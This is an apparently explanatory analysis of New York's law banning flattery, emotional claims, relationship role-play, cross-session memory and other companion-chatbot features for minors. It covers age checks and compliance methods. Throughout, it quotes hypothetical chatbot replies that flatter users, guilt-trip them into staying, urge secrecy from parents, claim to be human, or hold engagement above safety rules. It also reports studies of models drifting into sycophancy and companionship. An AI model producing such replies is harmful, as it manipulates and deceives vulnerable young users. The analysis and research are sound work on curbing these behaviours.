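These companies already have many of the parts New York requires but may need to arrange them differently. Article 48 requires the age check to come first, so a system that treats people as adults until something suggests otherwise does not comply, however good it is at spotting teenagers. OpenAI has said that it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age, which is closer to the New York model. That version would still have to turn off all twelve features, many of which, such as flattery and personal opinions, companies do not usually consider when they design a teenage mode.

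### A worked example

Two error rates describe how well an age check performs. *Age Assurance Rules* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026) calls them the false acceptance rate, here the share of minors who pass as adults, and the false rejection rate, the share of adults who fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts in New York, 10% of which belong to minors, and that 5% of minors pass the check and 8% of adults fail it.

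| | Gets the full version | Gets the restricted version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 828,000 | 72,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 833,000 | 167,000 | 1,000,000 |

The check keeps 95% of minors away from the banned features, and minors make up only 0.6% of the people who get them. But it also gives 72,000 adults the restricted version, more than fourteen for every minor who gets through. Adults make up 43% of the people on that version. The two error rates are fairly close, so most of this imbalance arises because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

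Now suppose the operator makes the check stricter, so that only 1% of minors pass but 20% of adults fail. The number of minors with the full version falls from 5,000 to 1,000, and the number of restricted adults rises from 72,000 to 180,000. For each additional minor stopped, 27 more adults are restricted. Whether the stricter check is worthwhile depends on how much the features harm minors and how much adults lose without them, and the error rates measure neither.

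Adding a second method lets more adults through, but also more minors. Suppose everyone who fails the first check tries another, which 75% of the remaining adults and 5% of the remaining minors pass. The number of restricted adults falls from 72,000 to 18,000. But another 4,750 minors get through, for a total of 9,750, or nearly 10% of the minors, even though each method passes only 5% of those who try it. Winecoff and Cooper therefore want regulators to set accuracy limits for an operator's whole system as well as for each method. They still favour offering several methods, because people without a licence or a usable camera otherwise have no way to prove their age.

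The SAFE for Kids rules require platforms to measure how often a method wrongly rejects adults and to let users appeal, but they set no maximum error rate. An operator therefore has a legal reason to worry about the 5,000 minors and almost none to worry about the 72,000 adults. It does have a commercial reason to avoid rejecting adults, who pay for subscriptions and can leave. That may be enough to persuade the operator of a companion app to use a better check, because its customers want the banned features. The operator of a general assistant might not bother if it decides that most adults will barely notice the restricted version.

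Minors can also reach the full version by avoiding the age check. Rescorla and colleagues note that a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, can get around any check that a website applies only in certain places. A teenager in Queens who appears to be in New Jersey may never see an age check, though Article 48 still applies. Phone apps can check the device's location, so a VPN is less effective against them.

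Minors also differ in how hard they will try to get around restrictions. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish "safer defaults", which adjust a service for young people, from outright blocking, and they expect fewer attempts at circumvention where the default does not make the service worse. A pupil who wants help with chemistry has little reason to get around the restricted version, but a teenager who uses an app because it plays her boyfriend would lose the feature she uses it for. Attempts at circumvention are therefore likely to be far more determined on companion apps than on general assistants.

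### Privacy and anonymity

The most common objection to age checks is that all users have to submit to them so that operators can identify the minority who are under 18. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argues that every available method collects sensitive personal information and creates a barrier to using the internet. Writing about a California law, EFF added that no method is perfect at protecting private information, giving everyone access and handling sensitive data safely.

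Technical research largely supports the factual part of this objection. According to Rescorla and colleagues, the most common systems require users either to identify themselves by name, email address or phone number, or to send an image of their face to a company they may never have heard of. That company learns who the user is and which service they want to use. It usually tells the service only whether the user is old enough, but nothing technical prevents the two companies from combining their records, and the user cannot tell whether they have.

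Age checks could be more sensitive for companion chatbots than for social media, because people tell these chatbots about their health, marriages and sexual interests. Someone who has used one under a made-up name must now give somebody identifying information to keep using the same product. Even a leak showing only that they asked for a romantic chatbot could embarrass them.

The main legal reply is that section 1804 requires companies to delete the information immediately and bars them from using it for advertising or for training models. The rule is strong as written, but users have to trust companies to follow it, and it applies only to information collected *for the purpose* of the age check. Behavioural prediction mostly uses data that the operator already holds for other reasons, so the deletion duty barely applies to the method that feels least intrusive.

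Supporters can also point out that adults may refuse the age check and lose only the twelve features, keeping a chatbot that can explain a lease or debug a program. This is a good answer for many users of general assistants. It is less good for an adult who wants a character to write fiction with, or who has a chronic illness and wants the chatbot to remember last week's symptoms, because they must take the check to keep the features they use.

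Common Sense Media (2026), which led a coalition that commented on the draft SAFE for Kids rules, strongly supported the final version. Winecoff and Cooper take a position between the supporters and EFF. They accept age checks as one part of protecting young people but argue that regulators should not aim to stop every minor, because coming close would require more personal data and repeated checks for everyone. They also want operators to let rejected adults appeal without providing substantially more information than they did the first time.

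Better technology could remove much of the conflict. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets a user's phone prove to a chatbot operator that the user is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date, and without telling the issuer of the credential where it was used. Rescorla and colleagues rank this among the most private approaches, along with having the device itself enforce the restriction, but found that neither was widely deployed. A zero-knowledge proof would satisfy the fallback's anonymity option, but New York does not require operators to offer one. An operator can meet the same requirement with a face scan by an outside company, which needs no government identification but still sends that company a picture of the user's face.

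## What each of the twelve banned features means

Article 48 lists the twelve unsafe AI companion features in items (a) to (l), and an operator breaks the law by providing any of them to a known minor or to a user whose age it hasn't checked. The act defines only two of the terms that describe the banned behaviour, "deceptive as to minors" and "sexually explicit conduct". For the other terms, operators have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words and on how senators changed the wording between January and June.

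In the January draft, printed by the New York State Senate, most of the list (the items on personas, opinions, flattery and memory) gave examples of simulating "companionship or an interpersonal relationship". An operator could have argued that a chatbot's opinion on pizza toppings was lawful because it didn't simulate companionship. The bill's first amended version, the Senate's second printing, removed that heading and made each item a separate ban.

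Item (h) keeps some of the original idea. It covers any "other" design feature that simulates companionship, which implies that the features in the items before it do so too. Common Sense Media's fact sheet also described the bill as banning features that "simulate companionship through personification, emotional engagement" and other means. An operator accused over a trivial remark could use both points to argue for a narrow reading, but that reading would go against the plain wording of the individual items.

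### Posing as a person or a friend: (a), (b), (g) and (h)

Item (a) bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or feels human emotions. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old "I'm Jake, I'm 16 and I live in Rochester" breaks this rule. So does one that says it is an AI but adds that it felt lonely all afternoon, because claiming a human emotion is enough.

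A history lesson is a harder case. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to answer questions as Frederick Douglass. The operator could argue that a reply beginning "Speaking as Douglass might have" suggests only that the chatbot is imitating him. But item (a) also covers fictional characters, and hardly anyone believes that a chatbot is a fictional character. Legislators therefore seem to have meant the ban to cover at least some role-play that users recognize as role-play. Quoting Douglass and explaining his views in the third person would be safer, though less engaging for the pupil.

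Narrated fiction is different because, if the pupil asks for a story told by a frightened soldier, the output suggests that the soldier is human, not that the chatbot is. CCIA warned that the bill would "effectively eliminate" creative writing for young people. That exaggerates the effect on stories, but it is a fair prediction for role-play in which the chatbot speaks to the user as a human character.

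The January draft banned characters of every kind. The first amendment limited the ban to characters that are human, alive or emotional. A cartoon robot that talks about being a robot now appears to be lawful as long as it has no feelings, but a talking cat is harder to defend because cats are alive.

The January draft also banned a chatbot from calling itself "I", "my" or "me". The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, the sponsor's announcement, listed pronouns among the ways chatbots create emotional connections with minors. The Business Council of New York State replied that a shopping assistant would break the law by saying "I found three options for you". The bill's first amendment dropped the pronoun ban, so that sentence is now lawful. Since legislators considered banning first-person speech and decided against it, a court is unlikely to find that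 the word "I" alone suggests the chatbot is human. "I'm happy to help" is less certain to be lawful because it literally claims an emotion, but an operator loses nothing by replacing it with "Sure".

Item (b) bans a chatbot from stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or that it is an authority figure to them. "I'm your girlfriend" and "as your therapist" are clear breaches. The January draft listed romantic partner, friend, family member, coach and counselor as examples. The bill's first amendment deleted the examples and added authority figures. Claiming one of the deleted roles is probably still banned, because a friend has a personal relationship with the user and a counselor has a professional one.

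A maths chatbot that says "I'm your tutor, so let's look at question 4 again" is a borderline case. Tutoring is a profession and tutors have some authority over pupils, so read literally, the ban covers "I'm your tutor" but not the rest of the sentence. The operator can avoid the problem by having the chatbot teach without claiming to be a tutor.

Item (b) is harder to follow when the user assigns the role. If a lonely teenager types "you're my best friend", a warm thank-you implies that the chatbot accepts the role. The chatbot complies with item (b), and still responds to what the teenager said, if it explains that it is a computer program and cannot be a friend, but can help the teenager think about whom to call.

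Item (g) bans features that are deceptive as to minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The final text from the New York State Senate defines "deceptive as to minors" to cover outputs with a tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". An operator therefore cannot defend itself by showing that most 16-year-olds would not have been deceived. If a child asks whether she is talking to a real person and the chatbot answers "of course I'm real, silly", that answer violates both (g) and (a).

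Item (g) matters more where the chatbot makes no explicit claim. A seven-year-old might think a synthetic voice that breathes and says "um" is human, even if the chatbot never says so. Discussing machine consciousness is also risky. A chatbot can accurately tell a philosophy student that experts disagree about whether AI could be sentient, but item (g) treats the chatbot's own lack of sentience as a fact. The operator can let the chatbot describe the debate as long as it describes itself as a machine without feelings.

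Item (h) lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, "as identified via regulations". The better reading is that a chatbot's reply can't violate item (h) until Attorney General James issues a regulation. Fox Rothschild lists simulating companionship as a banned feature without mentioning regulations. The grammar leaves some room for that, because the phrase about regulations could apply only to deception, which comes just before it. But the January version of the item covered only companionship and ended with the same phrase. The first amendment inserted deception in the middle, and nothing suggests that senators meant to remove the condition for companionship.

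A "friendship level" that rises the more a teenager chats is an obvious candidate for a regulation. A counter showing how many days in a row a pupil has practised French would be borderline, because it rewards daily use but doesn't suggest that the chatbot cares about the pupil.

### Opinions, flattery and feelings: (c), (d) and (e)

Item (c) bans outputs framed as the chatbot's own "personal opinions or emotional appeals". "Please don't log off, I'll be so sad without you" is a clear breach. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking.

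The ban on opinions covers much more conversation that is harmless. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot what it thought of the ending of *The Great Gatsby*. "I loved it" is a personal opinion. "Many critics admire the ending, though some find the narrator too forgiving" reports other people's opinions and is lawful. "The ending works because the narrator has stopped trusting everyone else" is a judgement, but it isn't presented as the chatbot's own, so it is probably lawful too.

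This item appears to apply even when the pupil asks for an opinion, because the first amendment added the words "prompted or unprompted" to it. Popular AI (2026) raised this question in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asking whether a chatbot must avoid opinion-like phrasing even when a user types "What do you think?"

Because item (c) depends on framing, operators can comply fairly easily by rewording, but this can present a debatable view as a fact. If a chatbot writes "the ending fails" instead of "I think the ending fails," the pupil gets less warning that others disagree. It would be better to attribute the view to someone or give the arguments on both sides. "I think" can also express uncertainty about a fact, as in "I think the answer is 12," and a court should not confuse that with an opinion.

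The bill's first amendment also narrowed the item to the chatbot's own opinions and appeals. The January wording could have covered a persuasive essay in the pupil's voice or a letter asking parents to pay for a school trip, but the amended wording does not.

Item (d) bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The January version covered only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. If a chatbot praises a teenager's independence after he says he has stopped taking prescribed medicine without telling his doctor, it violates both versions. If it calls him the finest poet of his generation after he submits a clumsy poem, it violates only the final version, because nobody's safety is at stake.

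A court would probably conclude that senators meant to ban flattery even when it is harmless, because they removed the safety condition from the flattery item but kept one in item (k), on engagement. Item (k) still applies only where engagement overrides safety guardrails.

The act does not define flattery. The word ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise, so accurate feedback should be lawful. For example, "Your second paragraph is clear because it gives a reason" tells a pupil something true and useful. "Good question" is borderline. It is a fair comment when said once to a pupil who has noticed something the textbook missed, but a chatbot that says it before every answer is giving empty praise to please the user. Popular AI asked whether "That's a smart question" could be a violation and found no direct answer in the text. The simplest solution is for operators to remove stock compliments,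 since the answers are just as good without them.

Sycophancy also includes agreeing too readily, even without praise. For example, a chatbot that gives in when a pupil insists that seven times eight is 54 has put pleasing the user ahead of being right.

Brinsa reports a more difficult example from the Future of Privacy Forum, which asked whether a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is offering encouragement or banned flattery. Flattery may be a smaller problem for the operator than items (a) and (b). Pride is a human emotion, which raises an issue under item (a), and the sentence sounds like a parent or teacher, which raises one under item (b). "Telling someone about this can make it easier to get help" encourages the child without raising any of those issues.

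Item (e) bans unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot clearly breaks this rule if a child asks for the capital of Ohio and it replies, "Columbus. You seem lonely tonight, do you want to talk?" If the child writes, "I've been stuck on this for three hours and I hate it", the chatbot may answer that this sounds frustrating, because the child raised the subject. Brinsa's borderline case is a study assistant that calls an assignment frustrating when the pupil hasn't mentioned frustration. It is safer for the assistant to comment on the assignment ("this one has a lot of steps") than on the pupil's mood.

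Legislators took this wording almost unchanged from Article 47's definition of an AI companion, as set out by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY). In 2025 New York treated the behaviour as a sign that a product needed safeguards, but a year later it classed the behaviour itself as unsafe for minors. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum also noticed this shift.

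### The twelve-hour memory limit: (f)

Item (f) bans the use of information about the user's health or well-being, or about "matters personal to the user", if the user gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The table shows how the two limits work together when a user tells a chatbot at 8 a.m. on Monday that she has panic attacks.

| When the chatbot uses the information | Lawful under item (f)? |
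|---|---|
| 10 a.m. Monday, same session | Yes |
| 10 a.m. Monday, after she starts a new session | No, because she gave it in an earlier session |
| 9 p.m. Monday, same session | No, because more than twelve hours have passed |
| Tuesday, just after she mentions the attacks again | Yes, because she has supplied the information afresh |

The act does not define a session. An operator could reasonably treat a session as ending either when the user logs out or whenever she closes the app. The choice matters for short gaps between uses, but no definition can extend the memory beyond twelve hours.

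The item restricts the use of personal details, not their storage. Every printed version of the bill used the word "use" or "using", although LaCasse reported that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, and the sponsor's January announcement also referred to storing it. Under the bill's wording, an operator may keep old conversations and let the user scroll through them, as long as the chatbot does not draw on the personal details. Avoiding those details becomes difficult if the user reopens an old conversation and types a new message, because a chatbot normally processes the earlier messages again to write its next reply.

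A tutoring chatbot would clearly breach the ban if it said, "Yesterday you said your parents were splitting up, so I've kept tonight's study plan short." A tutor that remembers a pupil's trouble with fractions is a borderline case. CCIA complained that businesses could not tell what "matters personal to the user" covered, and predicted that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the pupil. The phrase comes directly after health and well-being, which suggests that it covers similarly private matters, and a score on a fractions quiz is not obviously one of them. But if a pupil has told the tutor that she has dyslexia, that is probably health information, and the tutor could not use it the next day unless she mentioned it again.

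The restriction covers only information acquired *from the user*. If a parent enters a child's dyslexia in a separate parental account, that information arguably comes from another source. This argument could let operators keep some useful information in the chatbot's memory, but nobody has tested it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's best-known objection is about a child who mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Brinsa explains that the law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier disclosure to warn the child. The example shows that item (f) has no exception for helpful uses, but the chatbot can avoid this danger without memory by telling everyone who asks that the bar contains peanuts and is unsafe for people with an allergy. Memory is much harder to replace when a child has talked about suicide.

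### When a user may be in danger

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot on Monday night that she wants to die. The chatbot directs her to a crisis service, as Article 47 requires. On Tuesday she asks a question that would be harmless from most people but worrying from someone who had said that the night before. Item (f) bars the chatbot from taking her disclosure into account because it concerned her mental health and came from an earlier session, and Article 48 has no exception for emergencies.

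Article 47 does not clearly override that restriction, because its crisis duty depends on what the user *expresses*, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. An operator can meet that duty by referring the girl to crisis services on Monday, even if the chatbot retains nothing from the conversation on Tuesday. An operator can therefore comply with both laws, though their combined result is bad.

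Section 1804 provides that Article 48 does not "supersede, amend, or repeal" Article 47. If a crisis protocol could not detect an expression of suicidal intent without earlier disclosures, this clause would give the operator a good argument for using them. The clause offers less protection to an operator that wants to do more than Article 47 requires. It may offer none to the operator of a general assistant, which Article 47 arguably does not cover.

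The ban on unprompted emotional questions causes a smaller conflict. If a user writes that nobody would notice if he were gone, item (e) should allow the chatbot to ask "Are you thinking about suicide?" because the question responds directly to what he wrote. The conflict arises when the signs are indirect. If a user's messages become shorter and flatter over an evening but never mention feelings, a chatbot that asks how he is doing risks breaking the rule. Asking on Tuesday about something he disclosed on Monday would break both (e) and (f).

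The rules also affect how a chatbot responds once it notices the danger. "I'm scared for you, please promise me you'll stay safe" claims an emotion and makes an emotional appeal. The chatbot can avoid both by telling the user that he can call or text 988, the national crisis line, and encouraging him to contact an adult he trusts.

Complying with Article 48 could weaken the claim that Article 47 applies. An operator that removes personalised memory and unprompted emotional questions from its version for minors could argue that this version lacks two of the three traits that define an AI companion under Article 47 and so needs no crisis protocol. The state would answer that the operator designed one system with different settings, which is probably right for an app that offers companionship to adults. That answer is less convincing for a separate product built only for teenagers. Item (i)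 would still ban such a product from promoting suicide, but Article 48 does not require any chatbot to detect a crisis or refer the user for help.

James is unlikely to sue a company for using a child's disclosure to protect that child, but the company's lawyers may still advise it to follow the literal text. A regulation that expressly allowed companies to use earlier disclosures for crisis response would remove the reason for that advice. Until then, an operator can have the restricted version give every user crisis information when a question could indicate danger, whatever the user said the day before. This does not depend on memory, though some users will find it irritating.

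### Harmful content: (i), (j) and (l)

Item (i) deals with suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and with the illegal use or abuse of alcohol and drugs. The chatbot may not endorse, promote or facilitate any of these. A chatbot clearly breaks this rule if it tells a despairing user that suicide is a reasonable choice. It can explain why Romeo and Juliet die without breaking the rule, because describing a suicide in a play neither endorses nor facilitates one.

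"Facilitate" is the broadest of the three verbs because a chatbot can facilitate something without approving of it. A 16-year-old wrestler who asks how to lose weight before Saturday might be following a coach's plan or might have an eating disorder. General advice to speak to a doctor is safe, but a strict diet plan may not be. A cocktail recipe could facilitate unlawful drinking if the user is 17 but not if the user is 40, and the operator of the restricted version often doesn't know the user's age.

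In the first two printings of the bill, item (i) also covered "substantial physical harm to others", but the final amendment removed those words. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to injure a classmate therefore does not violate item (i), although it could violate item (k) or other laws.

Item (j) bans encouraging users to keep their conversations with the chatbot secret, to isolate themselves, or to avoid help from licensed professionals or appropriate adults. A chatbot that says "Don't tell your mom about us, she wouldn't understand" would clearly breach it. CCIA pointed out that the ban on encouraging people to "self-isolate" could cover public health advice, such as telling someone with a contagious disease to stay at home. The wording does allow that reading, but a court would probably see from the rest of the item that legislators meant cutting a child off from other people. The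 chatbot can also recommend calling a friend while staying at home.

Privacy advice is a more serious borderline case. A gay teenager with hostile parents may ask how to keep a conversation private on a shared computer. Instructions for deleting the history could count as encouraging secrecy, even if they protect him. The chatbot would be more likely to comply if it also suggested talking to a trustworthy adult, such as a school counselor, because the item refers to "appropriate" adults and does not require the child to tell his parents.

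Item (l) bans outputs that are, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material. Explicit sexual role-play with a teenager would clearly breach it. A factual answer about contraception is a borderline case, since someone could argue that it facilitates sex. The definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from a part of federal law written for computer-generated images, and it focuses on graphic or lascivious depictions. It doesn't fit written text well, but ordinary sex education should fall outside it.

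The January draft had a separate ban on luring a user into sexually explicit interactions. The bill's first amendment deleted it, so flirtation that never becomes explicit no longer counts as a sexual violation under the list. Such flirtation will usually still violate item (a) or (b), because a chatbot can hardly flirt without implying feelings or a relationship.

An age check lifts Article 48's limits on these three items too, but some of what they cover, such as child sexual abuse material, is illegal no matter who requests it.

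### Engagement above safety: (k)

Item (k) bans outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The phrase is ungrammatical but appears to mean that a chatbot may not override its own safety rules to keep someone talking. For example, an operator's rules might require the chatbot to stop role-play and give crisis information when a user mentions self-harm. A chatbot that stayed in character to keep the user from leaving would violate item (k).

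Asking "Do you want me to quiz you on the next chapter?" also encourages the user to stay, but it is lawful under this item because it overrides no safety rule. A suggestion at 2 a.m. to play one more round is borderline, because it conflicts with a safety rule only if the operator has one that covers it, such as a rule that the chatbot should encourage children to sleep.

Item (k) creates a perverse incentive, because an operator with few guardrails has less to violate. A court could ask what guardrails the product should have had, but the text refers to the ones it has. Item (k) is therefore weaker than it sounds, and items (c) and (d) will do more to restrict the techniques that keep teenagers talking.

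### Whether one stray reply is a "design feature"

Generative models do not always behave the same way, so a chatbot that has avoided flattery in thousands of conversations may still tell one child that she is a genius. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum asked whether a single unexpected output like this could make the operator liable.

The act can be read two ways on whether a single banned reply counts as an unsafe feature. It defines unsafe features as "design features" that produce the banned behaviour "at any point" during an interaction. The operator would emphasise "design features". A design feature is something a company builds into a product or chooses to leave there, and section 1801 bans *providing* such features. One reply that the operator trained the model to avoid looks more like a fault than a design feature.

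The attorney general would stress the words "at any point", which suggest that the behaviour need not be frequent. The state could add that everything a chatbot writes results from its design, since no employee types the replies. News coverage has tended to read the law this way. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, for example, described the law as outlawing chatbot *messages* that use flattery.

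The operator has the better argument about an isolated reply, because the state's reading would leave the words "design feature" with almost no meaning. But a popular chatbot sends so many replies that few errors are isolated. If one in every 10,000 of a model's replies is flattering, and it sends restricted users 500,000 replies a day, they receive 50 flattering replies daily. An operator that knows this and leaves the model unchanged would struggle to argue that the behaviour is accidental. "At any point" can then sensibly be read to mean that a feature can be unsafe even if it appears only late in a conversation or under unusual conditions.

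The dispute matters most for items (a) to (e), because a few words from a chatbot can be enough to match them. Item (f) is easier to treat as design, because operators decide what their chatbots can remember. Brinsa warns companies not to assume that a generally well-behaved chatbot is enough to comply. Fox Rothschild notes that many other companion chatbot laws require "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. Under those laws, an operator can point to its efforts. Article 48 has no such defence, so the term "design feature" is the main protection in the text for a careful operator whose chatbot makes a mistake.

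### The complaint that the terms are unclear

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum criticised the categories as broadly worded and told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA similarly argued before the vote that businesses could not determine in advance whether their products complied. Some of the wording it quoted came from the January draft, including the version of the flattery ban that still had a safety condition. With that condition removed, operators do not have to judge when praise endangers a child, but they still have to decide what counts as flattery.

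The criticism applies much more to some items than to others. The twelve-hour limit is exact, although "session" is not, and the ban on promoting suicide is clear without a regulation. The difficulty is with items (b), (c), (d) and (e), which restrict things that friendly, helpful people do all the time and affect the largest number of harmless conversations. Opponents may use the same uncertainty to challenge the law under the Constitution.

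Supporters can reply that the attorney general may clarify the terms. Section 1803 lets her make any rules necessary to carry out and enforce the article, so she could define a session, give examples of lawful praise or explain when an error becomes a design feature. This is a good answer for terms that legislators left open, but she is not required to issue such rules.

A regulation also cannot change the act. James could decide that "good question" is not flattery, because "flattery" is open to interpretation. She would have much more trouble restoring the safety condition that senators deleted, or exempting allergies from a rule that expressly covers physical health. The legislature would have to make those changes.

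In the meantime, operators can comply by making the restricted version blander than the law requires. An operator that cannot tell lawful encouragement from flattery has a legal reason to remove both. This matters little for most homework questions, but it matters more for pupils who need encouragement to continue. CCIA mentioned special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners.

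## Building and testing a chatbot that complies

An operator can keep the banned features from minors by no longer offering them the product, running a separate version for them, or removing the features for everyone.

Character.AI withdrew its main feature for minors a year before Hochul signed the law. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chats with its AI characters (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). The deadline was 25 November, and the company would limit teenagers' chat time until then (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Teenagers can still use other parts of the service. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes a version for them with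 restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit.

Barring minors entirely is a reasonable choice for a companion app. People go to Character.AI to talk to game heroes and imitation celebrities, and a version that obeyed items (a) and (b) would have little left to offer them. But in New York, the operator would still have to check every adult's age before letting them in, and adults who refused would lose the whole chatbot instead of just twelve features.

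A separate, restricted version suits a general assistant because it can still do most of what teenagers use the assistant for. The operator must then maintain two versions and make sure each account reaches the right one. The restricted version also has to serve adults who have not passed an age check, so it should make sense to a 50-year-old and not keep telling users to ask their parents.

Removing the features for everyone avoids age checks and errors in sorting minors from adults. It is probably the cheapest choice for a homework tool, but the most expensive for a product whose adult users want role-play or a chatbot that remembers their illness. An operator could also remove flattery and claims of emotion for all users and keep only role-play and personal memory behind the age check, which would leave fewer differences between the two versions to test.

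### Controlling what the chatbot writes

Operators have four main technical methods, and each works on different items in the law's list.

| Method | Works best on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | (a) to (e), (g), (j) | Users can wear them down |
| Further training | (a) to (e), (g) | Needs access to the model, and can change other behaviour |
| Output filter | (i), (j), (l), and plain claims under (a) and (b) | Blocks harmless replies |
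| Separated memory | (f) | Discards useful information too |

Items (h) and (k) depend partly on the product around the model. For example, rewriting the model's instructions will not remove a "friendship level" from the screen.

The easiest method is to give the model instructions. A language model writes each reply by continuing a block of text, which usually opens with instructions from the operator that the user does not see. The operator can use these to tell the model not to claim feelings, not to present opinions as its own and not to praise a pupil without giving a reason. The operator can change them in minutes, even if it rents the model from another company.

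*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such instructions help. It ran 18 current chatbots through 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Half of the conversations had no added instructions. In the other half, the instructions gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first, explain that it was not human, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. With the instructions, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%.

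Many of these cases moved only from failing the standard to partly meeting it. On emotional dependence, the share that fully met the standard rose from about 4% to 18%. The instructions also worked better on behaviour they named than on getting the chatbot to notice signs of trouble, and failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An operator should therefore spell out each banned behaviour with examples, because a general request to be careful with teenagers is unlikely to stop a chatbot from praising every question.

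Further training changes the model itself. The operator collects pairs of replies, one with the banned behaviour and one without, and adjusts the model until it tends to produce the second kind. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because of sycophancy. It later added a training reward to reduce sycophancy, according to the company document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). Most businesses that rent a model cannot retrain it this thoroughly, so they have to choose a supplier whose model already behaves well.

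An output filter is a second program, often a smaller language model, that checks each draft reply before the user sees it. If the draft breaks a rule, the filter blocks it or has the chatbot write another. Filters are best at detecting content that is recognisable on its own, such as sexual material or "don't tell your mom". They are worse at enforcing item (e), because whether a remark about the user's mood was unprompted depends on what the user wrote earlier. A filter for item (f) would need a record of when the user first supplied each fact.

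A filter can miss unlawful replies and block lawful ones. Suppose that 1% of a model's draft replies contain a banned behaviour, and a filter catches 90% of those but also blocks 2% of lawful drafts. Out of 10,000 drafts, it blocks 90 of the 100 unlawful ones and 198 lawful ones. More than two-thirds of the blocked drafts are lawful, and 10 unlawful ones still reach users.

The reply that replaces a blocked one matters too. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, points out that safety tests usually count a refusal as a success even when it leaves the child worse off. A teenager who describes an eating disorder and gets an error message has been refused help. The filter should either make the model write a better answer or supply a prepared one that includes a crisis line.

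Separated memory is the most dependable of the four because ordinary software can enforce it. The model has no access to earlier messages unless the operator supplies them again or provides a summary. If the operator starts each restricted session empty and ends it before twelve hours have passed, nothing older can reach the model, and nobody has to decide which details were personal. A tutoring company could pass only a separate record of the maths topics a pupil has finished to the next session, since quiz scores are probably not "matters personal to the user".

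Telling the model to ignore personal details a user shared earlier is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models the same message after more and less personal conversations. In one conversation, a user told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. Several messages later, the user mentioned having to find the project's marking guide, and the model advised what to do if the search set off another attack. In the matched conversation without the disclosure, it gave only scheduling advice.

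Item (f) allows that reply within one short session, though item (e) might not. Across sessions, the reply would be a breach. Brinsa advises operators to check what information goes into each response, including anything retrieved from earlier conversations, such as summaries and user profiles. These can keep what a user confided even after the original message is gone.

### Why flattery and human-like talk persist

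Chatbots learn to write from text by people, who express feelings and opinions. Developers then train them further on human judgments, typically by having people compare two replies to the same message and adjusting the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. People often prefer a reply that agrees with them or sounds kind, so this training can lead a model to flatter users. An operator that removes flattery therefore removes part of what made the product popular.

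In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested whether general-purpose models encourage companionship. They collected 53 detailed accounts of companionship with a chatbot from Reddit users, sorted them into types of behaviour, and produced 368 test messages, such as a user telling the chatbot that it is the only one who understands them. Another model then rated how far each reply encouraged companionship or set a boundary. All four models, which were from 2025, encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Boundaries also tended to weaken when the user seemed vulnerable.

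Kaffee and colleagues attribute this to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. That is plausible, but they tested no raw models for comparison. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher provide more direct evidence. Their April 2026 paper in *Nature*, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), reported that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Giving a chatbot a gentle tone for teenagers may therefore make item (d) harder to satisfy.

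Human-like behaviour can also first appear later in a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots from 2024. A model playing the user held 960 five-turn conversations with each chatbot, and three other models checked the replies for 14 human-like behaviours, including claims of emotion, claims to have a body, and attempts to build a relationship. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the cases first appeared after the chatbot's opening reply. A human-like reply also made another more likely in the next turn.

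This is partly because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one affectionate sentence makes another more likely. The user's persistence also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy on questions about images and found higher rates over several turns than in one. On one of its measures, the rate rose from about 44% to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash.

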